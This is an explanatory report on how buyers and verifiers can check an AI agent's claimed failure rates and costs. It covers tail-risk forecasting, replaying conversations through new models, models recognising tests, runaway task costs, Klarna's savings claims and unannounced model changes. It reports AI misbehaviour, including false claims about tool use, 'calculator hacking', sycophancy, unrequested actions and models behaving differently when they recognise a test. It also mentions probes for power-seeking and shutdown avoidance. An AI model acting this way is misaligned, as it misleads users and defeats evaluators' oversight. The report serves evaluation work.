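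These errors are still large, but most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was under 0.02. The forecasts were much better in a smaller, more realistic experiment, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each query 100 to 500 times and any answer containing a key piece of information counted as a success. There, forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average factor of about 1.5. In some cases, no test query succeeded more than half the time but a later one did. A developer relying on the method would have missed a quarter of these cases.

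Jones and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, and copying itself elsewhere. Their estimates of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. They caution that answers to artificial multiple-choice questions might not match what a model does in open-ended work.

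The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues believe the line could be extended to billions of queries, but nobody has checked this, and in a related experiment their forecasts became more exaggerated the further they extrapolated. The invented agent would handle 5.2 million tasks in the claim period, so to stay within a factor of a thousand, the developer would have to test at least 5,200 queries, asking each one many times.

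A more serious limit is that the test queries and the later ones came from the same source, so the method addresses a larger number of queries of the same kind but not new kinds. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that customers may find new uses for it.

### Estimating small probabilities with fewer samples

Testing a model only once on each query can be very misleading, though testing it thousands of times on each takes a lot of computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer to each, but complied at least once with 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times.

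To reduce the cost, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal calculations, which makes it refuse less often. They then collect k answers from the unsafe version and correct for the change:

estimated probability = (1/k) × sum over the harmful answers of (probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version)

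As a simplified example, suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the original model is a thousand times less likely to write each of those answers. A tester who takes 500 samples from the unsafe version would see about 50 harmful answers and count each as one-thousandth. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the tester had taken the 500 samples from the original model instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

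The unsafe version must still resemble the original. If it mostly writes answers the original would almost never write, the estimate becomes erratic. An automatic search therefore chooses how strongly to alter the model. The results generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in response to harmless questions, though it was tested on only 20 questions for each.

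Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of complying with one request for ways to spread xenophobia, but a 19% chance with a reworded version. A tester who tries only one wording of each request could therefore easily miss one that is likely to produce a harmful answer.

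Finally, they split the 7,725 reworded requests at random, using 30% as a test set and 70% as a stand-in for deployment. If F is the share of test requests whose risk is at or below a danger level, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds that level is 1 − Fⁿ. Predictions from the test set agreed well with the results for the other 70%.

This forecast is much easier than the ones Jones and colleagues attempted. The deployment set was only a little over twice as large as the test set. Each request had 25 versions, which were split at random between the two sets, so nearly every request in the deployment set also had a reworded version in the test set. The result shows that results on some wordings of a request can predict results on others, but it is weak evidence about requests on new subjects.

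The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which few outside testers have. The developer of the hypothetical agent might also lack this access if it rents the underlying model from another company. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering.

### Replaying real conversations through a new model

Another approach is to use real conversations as the test. Williams and colleagues call their version *deployment simulation*:

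1. They draw recent conversations with the current model at random and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. An AI grader checks each reply against fixed definitions of known misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader measures the new model's real replies.

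They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and published both forecasts and later observed rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. These are seven of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they measured for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
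| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across all three releases. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was 21 times too low.

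The direction of the errors matters to a buyer who wants an upper limit on how often a system misbehaves. For GPT-5.4, 12 of the 20 forecasts were too low and seven were too high. The largest overestimate was off by a factor of about 1.5, and nine of the 12 underestimates were off by more. Multiplying every forecast by four would have brought all of them up to or above the observed rates, except the one for calculator hacking.

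The simulation was not clearly better than assuming that the new model would behave like the previous one. It gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. These are the cases that matter to buyers, but nobody knows in advance which they will be.

A verifier should also ask when a developer made its forecast. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the observed rates. The figures in the table come from the later forecasts. The team could not have fitted these forecasts to the results, but they came too late to inform a decision about whether to release the model.

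To find the source of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from its real rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors, for example because tools behaved differently than in real use. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

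The observed rates also cover a short period, from 7 to 21 days after GPT-5.4's release, so the study does not show whether the forecasts would have held for a year. In the older models' data, rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions may explain part of that variation, but the variation is still a reason not to treat two weeks as typical.

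In the invented example, the verifier can check this method because the version changes on day 15. The developer could replay the first 14 days of conversations through the newer version and forecast its rate of minor incidents, such as promising refunds outside company policy. The verifier could then compare the forecast with the newer version's actual record from days 15 to 28. If the forecast were wrong by a factor of ten for minor incidents, the buyer should not trust the method for severe ones.

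Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their work depends on files and websites that may have changed since. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could also cause the harm the developer wants to predict. The invented developer would need a copy of its order database and a payment system that sends no money.

Williams and colleagues had an AI model imitate the tools in about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitating model could consult the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, and earlier responses from the tools. Another model, asked to tell real continuations from simulated ones, mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4's simulated misbehaviour rates were also close to its real ones. The study includes forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding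 agent, but no later observed rates to compare them with. OpenAI has kept using such simulations, and its system card for GPT-6 Astra describes one with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks.

### Models that recognise tests

Test results apply to wider use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which look for harmful or deceptive intentions.

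Recent models can recognise tests very well. When Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, and wrongly labelled 5.4% of those from real use as tests. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Some of its mistakes on real conversations are understandable, because the users in them were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

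A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. The team therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks that it was in an alignment test. Such remarks appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in two groups of alignment tests, but in 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about oversight more generally, such as what a grader might want, appeared in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations.

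Even a large test can provide little evidence about a model's ordinary behaviour if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. A tester who runs 1,000 tests without a failure has learned about the model's ordinary behaviour from only ten of them. Ten tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. In practice, nobody knows how often recognition changes behaviour, so the tester cannot calculate how much weight to give the results.

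Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that giving a model an apparently unobserved chance to do harm can show that it is misaligned if it takes the chance, but cannot show that it is safe if it doesn't, because it may have recognised the test. This is right for a model that deliberately hides its intentions, but it is less of a problem for ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a refund policy, because a model has no obvious reason to avoid them only during tests.

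Replayed conversations remove most of the clues that a model is being tested. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, about the same as for real conversations. Remarks about being in a test and reasoning about oversight also occurred at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. This similarity is probably the strongest argument for replay, because conventional tests differed greatly from real use on every measure.

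### New users, longer tasks and new tools

A forecast can fit the data from the window well and still fail afterwards because people start using the system differently. Suppose that during the window, 1 task in 10,000 includes an attempt to trick the agent into giving an improper refund, and 2% of these attempts work. A customer then posts a trick online that works half the time, all later attempts use it, and attempts become ten times as common. Improper refunds would rise from 1 in 500,000 tasks to 1 in 2,000, even though the agent had not changed.

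Longer tasks give a system more chances to fail. If 1 reply in 100,000 contains a severe error and errors are independent, about 1 in 20,000 tasks with five replies will contain a severe error, compared with about 1 in 500 tasks with 200 replies. Early mistakes can also lead to later ones, and replaying a single reply cannot reveal this. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts, but a chat is usually much simpler than an agent's work, which can involve hundreds of tool calls.

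New tools can change results even faster. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test of hacking ability in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. Tools also allow kinds of failure that are impossible for a chatbot that cannot act. In coding tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, though it still did so rarely.

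Other conditions may arise only after the data window ends. The invented buyer might start selling in another country or change its returns policy, and the agent would then get questions that no earlier customer had asked.

Supporters of replay can answer that two years of change in what people ask had only a moderate effect on forecasts of common misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that researchers gathered in 2023 and 2024 from people using much older models. The average forecast error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An outside verifier could therefore get a rough forecast for a chatbot without seeing any of the developer's records.

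This is good evidence for ordinary chat, but it may not apply to the buyer's situation. The study's ChatGPT conversations did not include those of business customers or of companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models. Anthropic made similar exclusions when it let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR analyse samples of about 250,000 conversations each from April and May 2026. A customer-support agent is the type of use that both companies left out. The buyer's own records would be a better source. If human staff currently answer the buyer's customers, the developer could replay those conversations through the agent, and the test would at least contain the right customers and products.

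Grading remains a problem even with real traffic. Williams and colleagues used the same AI grader for the forecasts and the observed rates, so the two would still match if the grader missed a type of failure in both. For some kinds of deception, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, which might be harder to understand in later models.

It also does not solve the problem of rare failures. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If the invented agent's tasks have five replies on average, the buyer's limit of 1 severe incident in 100,000 tasks is 1 in 500,000 replies, which is too rare to measure this way. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing riskier conversations and correcting for that choice afterwards, but have not yet done this. Replaying each conversation many times would help to find failures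 that depend on the model's random choice of words, but not failures that only happen in situations missing from the sample.

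## Cost figures from a short period

The buyer in the invented example also wants the average task to cost less than $0.50 over the next 12 months. The developer's evidence is an average of $0.42 across 10,000 itemised tasks. That figure depends on what the developer counts, and a few very expensive tasks can raise the average a lot.

### What belongs in the cost of a task

A buyer who is planning a budget needs to know what it costs to get a task done properly:

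cost per completed task = (usage charges + retries + human review + correction of errors + share of set-up) / tasks completed to standard

Usage charges cover the model and any paid tools. Human review includes routine checks and the cases the agent hands to a person. Correcting an error might mean recovering a mistaken refund and answering the customer's second complaint. The buyer and developer should agree in advance on what "to standard" means. For example, it could mean that the customer does not return with the same problem within two weeks.

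A short window can easily distort set-up costs. If connecting the hypothetical agent to the buyer's order system cost $200,000, that would be $0.50 per task over 400,000 tasks, but about $0.04 per task over the 5.2 million tasks of a full year. The buyer has to decide how many tasks to spread the cost over.

Cost figures can easily leave out failed attempts. *WorkFactory* (2026), a paper on training agents for professional work, calculates cost per task from runs that finished without a recorded software error, and excludes tasks with no such run. This may be reasonable for comparing models, but a customer usually pays for the failed runs too. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, completes 80 at $0.40 each, and crashes on the other 20 after spending $0.80 on each. Leaving out the crashes gives an average cost of $0.40 per task. Including them gives $0.48 per attempt, or $0.60 per completed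 task.

Failed attempts can also cost more than successful ones. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. The models generally used more text on the 100 problems that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. Bai and colleagues think the models keep retrying and re-reading because they cannot reliably detect when they are unable to solve a problem. In the most expensive runs, the models often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly, and were no more accurate than in moderately priced runs.

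A setting that costs less per run can cost more per solved task if it fails more often. In one coding task in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a model working from the original problem description succeeded 47% of the time when set to think briefly and 99% of the time when set to think longer. At those rates, the brief setting is cheaper per solved task only if each run costs less than about half as much. With better-structured descriptions, the model succeeded on this task nearly 100% of the time at every setting, so the saving may depend on how customers write their requests.

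The calculations below assume that the invented developer's $0.42 already follows the formula, including a fair share of set-up.

### Token prices and task costs

AI companies usually charge by the *token*, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower cost per task, because the number of tokens per task can rise. In an example from the business school IMD, the price of a unit of AI work falls from $1 to 10 cents, but a job that took one unit now takes 50, so the bill rises from $1 to $5.

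Agents use many tokens because they work in steps and usually re-read the earlier steps each time. Bai and colleagues found that coding agents used more than 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chats about code. Suppliers charge less for cached input, which is text the model has recently processed and stored, but the volume can outweigh the discount. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used coding agents in their daily work. Re-reading cached text accounted for about 60% of the cost at list prices, and writing new text for 11%.

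The proportions were very different in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, which used the list prices of the model Kimi K3. At the low thinking setting, cached input made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the cost, while output made up under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost. A buyer therefore can't safely apply one supplier's average price per token to another supplier's token count. The buyer needs the quantity and price of each kind of token.

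Suppose model charges make up $0.20 of the invented agent's $0.42. If the token price halved but the next version used three times as many tokens, model charges would rise to $0.30 and the total to $0.52. The buyer's costs would then be over the limit, even though the developer could truthfully advertise a 50% cut in the token price.

Higher costs may still be good value if the agent is doing more. Redwood Research argues that the cost per task has risen because models now complete longer tasks, and that frontier models still cost about 3% as much as human labour on tasks they complete half the time. That argument doesn't help a buyer whose customers ask the same questions as before and whose contract assumes a cost of $0.50.

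### One task in 20,000

Suppose one in 20,000 of the invented agent's tasks runs out of control, perhaps because the agent keeps calling a tool that never returns a usable answer, and costs $2,000 before somebody stops it. Such tasks add $0.10 ($2,000 / 20,000) to the average cost per task. If ordinary tasks average $0.42, the true average is $0.52, which is above the buyer's limit.

The probability that a random sample of 10,000 tasks contains no such case is:

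(1 − 1/20,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.5) ≈ 61%

The developer would then honestly report $0.42. The sample has a 30% chance of containing exactly one runaway task, which would raise its average to $0.62, and a 9% chance of containing two or more, which would raise it to at least $0.82. No sample of this size would give an average near the true $0.52. A developer who found one $2,000 task among 10,000 might also remove it as an outlier, which would bring the average back to $0.42.

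The usual 95% confidence interval does not account for the runaway tasks, because it estimates variation from the same sample that missed them. The interval is the sample average plus or minus 1.96 times the sample standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If the ordinary costs have a standard deviation of $0.40, it runs from about $0.41 to $0.43. But the runaway tasks raise the true standard deviation to about $14, so the interval is roughly 35 times too narrow.

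Resampling, also called the bootstrap, fails for the same reason. A computer draws 10,000 tasks from the sample with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates their average cost, then repeats the process thousands of times. It can't draw a $2,000 task if the original sample has none.

Agents' costs can be very uneven in real use. The average session in the *TraceLab* data cost $9.70, but half cost $0.61 or less, and the most expensive 1% cost at least $178 each, which makes up at least 18% of all spending. Single requests averaged $1.01, with a median of $0.33. Their costs were less uneven because a session could contain anything from one request to well over a hundred. These developers were mostly doing research programming, so the figures can't be applied to customer support, but they do show that relying on an average cost per session can carry very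 different risks from relying on an average cost per request.

The cost of even a single task can vary widely between runs. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, a model's most expensive run on a problem typically used about twice as many tokens as its cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Repeating a few test tasks would therefore give a poor estimate of the highest costs.

### Caps, full bills and stress scenarios

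A spending cap is the most direct remedy because it limits how much a runaway task can cost. Suppose the invented developer stops every task at $20 and passes it to an employee, whose time costs another $10. The table shows the effect if the ordinary average stays at $0.42 and an uncapped runaway task costs $2,000:

| How often a task runs out of control | Chance that a sample of 10,000 contains none | True average without a cap | True average with a cap |
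|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | $0.44 | $0.42 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 61% | $0.52 | $0.42 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 14% | $0.82 | $0.43 |
| 1 in 3,340 | 5% | $1.02 | $0.43 |

The last row applies the rule of three to costs. After 10,000 tasks without a runaway, the 95% upper bound on the frequency of runaways is about 1 in 3,340. Without a cap, even an average of $1.02 is consistent with the sample, but with a cap the claim passes by a wide margin in every row.

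The cap has to cover everything the task can spend money on, including retries and any other agents it starts. The cap can be ordinary code, so a verifier can test it as it would the refund cap, by submitting a task designed to loop. A cap set too low would also stop some useful work, and the buyer should count those tasks as incomplete.

An agent's own prediction is a weaker safeguard. Bai and colleagues asked models to estimate their token use before starting. The estimates correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use (0.39 or less) and were consistently too low. Bai and colleagues suggest using such estimates for rough early warnings.

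Full billing records help because they cover the 390,000 tasks that the developer didn't itemise. At one runaway task in 20,000, the hypothetical window would contain about 20 of them, and the total cost would be around $208,000 instead of $168,000. Dividing the full bill by the number of tasks would reveal the problem even if nobody had itemised the expensive ones. But 20 is a small enough number to vary considerably by chance. There is about a 16% chance that the window would contain 15 or fewer runaway tasks, in which case the complete bill would average less than $0.50 per task.

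Stress scenarios cover costs that may not have occurred in the window. The buyer could ask what would happen if the order database failed for a morning and every task retried ten times, or if customers discovered a request that keeps the agent busy for hours. The answers don't show how likely these events are, but they show which ones would push costs over budget and where a cap would help. A daily limit for the whole account would also catch a fault that makes thousands of tasks slightly too expensive, which a limit per task would miss.

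### Price trends and the months they cover

A buyer might accept a figure close to the limit, hoping AI will get cheaper during the year. Published price trends offer only limited support for this hope, partly because they measure different things.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test changed from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated each model's cost by multiplying the tokens it used on the test by the lowest available price, then compared models with similar scores. They focused on models that no earlier model beat on both score and cost. For these models, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 a year on difficult science questions and about 12 a year on competition mathematics.

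Over the same period, the cost of running the best-performing model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the test. Gundlach and colleagues explain that both trends can hold at once. If prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, running the best model costs ten times more. Buyers may therefore save money if they stay at the same quality, but pay more if they always move to the newest top model.

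The evidence for software work, which is closer to what agents do, was much weaker. The estimated fall was 4.7-fold a year, but it came from 13 data points, and the 90% interval ran from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost half. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that this is consistent with no progress.

Zhu (2026), an economist not involved in *TraceLab*, studied list prices per token from January 2025 to July 2026 in *The Price of Intelligence*. The study found that the prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year, while prices adjusted for capability, as estimated from test scores, fell by about 40% a year. Nearly all of the difference came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price, so a buyer who stays with one version shouldn't expect much of the 40% fall.

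The decline was also uneven. Two months, February and September 2025, accounted for half of it, and the adjusted price did not fall between January and July 2026. Starting the calculation one month later reduces the annual fall to 35%. Adding August 2026 increases it to 52%, but only because Zhu had to take that month's prices from a different source. The first version of the paper included August, but the revised version leaves it out of the main result.

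Zhu's estimates of the price per completed task depend even more on the method. They come from a regression that compares prices while holding capability constant, and Zhu ran it on blocks of 7 months, blocks of 13 months, and all the months together. A series can begin only once its first block is full, so the longer blocks produce a shorter series. Converted from logarithms, the annual changes are:

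| Regression | Months covered | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-month blocks | September 2025 to July 2026 | 120% rise | 15% fall to 475% rise |
| 13-month blocks | March to July 2026 | 38% fall | 77% fall to 86% rise |
| All months together | April 2025 to July 2026 | 36% rise | 46% fall to 326% rise |

Every interval includes the possibility of no change, so the data don't establish whether AI work was becoming cheaper or more expensive, although someone quoting only one row could claim that it was quickly doing either. In the revised version, Zhu withdraws the per-task result reported in the first. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single set of measurements in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months. The series therefore can't show whether a model's token use changed over time.

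Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, based on the cheapest way to reach each level of performance. Zhu's per-task prices can't be used to test that estimate because they cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's frontier. The estimate applies to a customer who can always switch to the cheapest suitable model. The invented buyer could do that only by repeatedly replacing the agent and verifying each replacement.

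### Separating the causes of a change in cost

The average cost over a short period can also be unrepresentative because the deployment is new. Staff may check more replies in the first weeks, which raises the average, or the developer's engineers may fix problems without charging for their time, which lowers it. Weekly cost figures since launch, with staff hours listed separately, would show whether costs have stabilised.

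Seasonal demand changes the mix of tasks. If holiday gift returns make up 10% of the invented agent's tasks next year, as in the earlier example, and the other tasks cost $0.42 each, the year's average cost per task stays below $0.50 only if a gift return costs less than $1.22.

To separate price from usage, a verifier can multiply the tokens logged in the window by the prices in the buyer's contract. This removes temporary discounts and credits that the buyer won't receive. Zhu notes that enterprise discounts are mostly confidential, so list prices may not match what customers pay. Prices for an old model can also rise. Gundlach and colleagues saw this happen when cheap suppliers stopped offering older models. They excluded these increases because they were measuring technical progress, but the buyer would have to pay the higher prices.

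Changes in quality are harder to see than savings because they appear later. Suppose a new version saves $0.03 per task but makes one extra $40 refund error in every 1,000 tasks. The errors add $0.04 per task, so the net cost rises by $0.01 per task, but the data will show a saving if customers report the errors after the measurement period ends. A cost comparison is fair only if it applies the same standard for a completed task to both periods and allows the same time for complaints.

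### Klarna's first month

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna published savings claims for a customer-service assistant after one month of use. In the announcement, reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, Klarna said the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations and done the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. OpenAI repeated these figures, but it supplied the underlying technology and so was not an independent source.

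Klarna's chief executive told the magazine Inc. that he expected the assistant to improve profit by $40 million that year, according to an extract on Human Progress. If the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations every month for a year, it would have saved about $1.45 per conversation. Klarna had measured the number of conversations, but the $40 million was a forecast from about four weeks of use. Those weeks fell after the Christmas shopping season, and the savings depended on whether Klarna would employ fewer agents and whether the quality would last.

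Later accounts support the claim about capacity better than the claim about quality. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* says the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents by early 2026, which, if correct, suggests that its capacity grew. Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* describes the company recruiting human agents again after reports of dissatisfied customers and poor support. Sacra's account is less negative, with people serving VIP customers while the assistant answers the easy questions. If the assistant already received mostly easy questions in its first month, comparing its speed with the earlier average for human agents would have exaggerated the improvement.

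The $40 million is difficult to check against Klarna's accounts. In December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that the company's headcount had fallen by 22% to 3,500, mostly through attrition, so the reduction does not directly measure how many jobs the assistant had replaced. Klarna's results for the last quarter of 2025 show operating expenses 8% lower and headcount 49% lower than in late 2022, while revenue had more than doubled. Klarna credits AI for much of this, but the comparison starts more than a year before the assistant's launch and covers the whole company. Monthly figures for the cost of each resolved inquiry, including human follow-up, would be much better evidence of what the assistant saved.

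## Finding out whether the system has changed

Results from the window apply to later months only if the system stays the same. In the invented example, the developer told the buyer that a new version replaced the old one on day 15. Other changes may go unreported, sometimes because nobody at the developer has noticed them. The buyer therefore needs evidence that the agent in use next month is still the version on record.

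### What can change under the same name

A product can keep its name while any of these things change:

| What changes | Who can see it directly | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | The company that hosts the model | Fingerprints of the weight files, with the host's deployment log |
| Instructions | The product's developer | The full text sent to the model with each request |
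| Tools | The developer and the owner of each connected system | Dated tool definitions and permissions |
| Safeguards | The developer, or the host for filters it runs itself | Code, model and threshold settings for each safeguard |
| Routing between models or servers | Whoever runs the router | The model and server that answered each request |
| Serving software and default settings | The host | Software versions, hardware type and settings, with dates |
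| Users and attackers | The buyer and the developer, if they can read conversations | Weekly counts of each type of task and attack |

Outsiders can see little of this. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that they typically have no control over internal logging either. The invented developer may be partly an outsider too, if it rents its model from another company. It could then give the buyer an honest list of its own changes and still miss a change the other company made to the weights.

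Instructions are especially easy to change. In 2025, xAI's assistant Grok ran with modified instructions on the platform X in three incidents, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's coding agent in the spring of 2026:

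- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks. It reversed this on April 7 after users complained.
- On March 26, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made this happen on every later turn as well, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep messages short, which reduced coding quality. It removed the instruction on April 20.

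These changes did not affect Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. A verifier who tested the model through the API would have found nothing wrong while users of the coding agent were complaining. Someone who used Opus 4.6 in the agent throughout would have gone through six version changes in 47 days, counting reversals, with no more than 22 days between one change and the next. A 28-day record from that period would have covered at least two versions.

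Developers also release new models often. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 about two months later, on April 16. At that pace, about six new models would come out during the hypothetical buyer's 12-month claim period. A model can also change while keeping its name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT.

### Version logs and file fingerprints

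A verifier should start with the developer's version log, a dated list of every change to the items in the table. For a gradual release, the log should also give the share of requests that each version handled. The verifier can compare the log with automatically generated records, such as the deployment system's history. If the invented developer's log shows one change in 28 days and the deployment history shows nine, the developer should explain the other eight.

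Even a complete log shows only what engineers did, which may not reveal the effects. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in routing and serving software that made its models' answers worse in August and September 2025. On August 5, a routing error began sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. Deployments on August 25 and 26 introduced two more faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other sometimes dropped the most likely next word.

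A version log would have listed the August 29 change, but only as a routine adjustment. Complaints rose sharply the same day, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to the change. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

The routing error affected customers unevenly. On Amazon's cloud service it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. If a customer's request reached a wrong server, their follow-up messages were likely to go there too. A verifier should therefore test through the same supplier as the buyer, and from several accounts.

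Hashes, the short codes that also make logs tamper-evident, can show whether anyone has altered the files since the tests. The developer calculates a hash for each deployed file, including the weights, instructions, tool definitions and safeguard code, and gives the list to the verifier. If the hashes are the same a month later, so are the files. In the invented example, if the developer had not changed the refund cap's code, the verifier would expect its hash to be the same before and after day 15.

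A hash does not show how much a file has changed, because correcting one spelling mistake changes the hash as completely as replacing the whole file does. It also does not prove that the server used the file. The developer could keep the original weights on a disk and answer customers with a cheaper model.

Cryptographic proofs could close this gap by tying each answer to a particular model. Chauvin and colleagues mention one method that takes several minutes to produce a proof for a medium-sized language model, which is far too slow for customer support. A newer method, TOPLOC, needs much less computation, but both require the provider's cooperation. A simpler option is to run the fingerprinted files on a separate computer and compare the results with those from the live service.

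### Repeating the same test prompts

A fixed set of test prompts can reveal changes that are missing from the log. The verifier sends the prompts at regular intervals, using the same settings and grading rule each time. For the invented agent, the set might contain 200 refund requests and 200 attempts to obtain another customer's data. Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous automated monitoring for parts of a system that change quickly, such as the API's behaviour and configuration settings.

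An early study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared versions of ChatGPT on several sets of questions. Chauvin and colleagues point out that this approach takes thousands of queries and that the versions were publicly known to be different. The study is therefore evidence that successive versions can behave differently, but not that OpenAI secretly changed a version it had promised to keep. Cost is also an obstacle to regular monitoring. A later project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

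The grading rule can also create an apparent change. Suppose an automatic grader for the invented agent counts a reply as a refusal only if it contains the words "I can't refund". A new version that writes "I'm unable to refund" would seem to have stopped refusing, although it makes the same decisions. When a score changes suddenly, the verifier should read some of the replies that were graded.

Fixed tests can also miss a serious change because nobody thought to test for it. An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released over April 24 and 25, 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's test results had generally looked good, and that the small number of users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something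 was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the instructions late that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Within five days, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old version, the update, the update with new instructions, and the old version again. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

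Anthropic's tests had similar gaps. Its instruction to keep messages short passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop. In the 2025 case, the tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A verifier should therefore examine the agent's intermediate steps as well as whether it completed the task.

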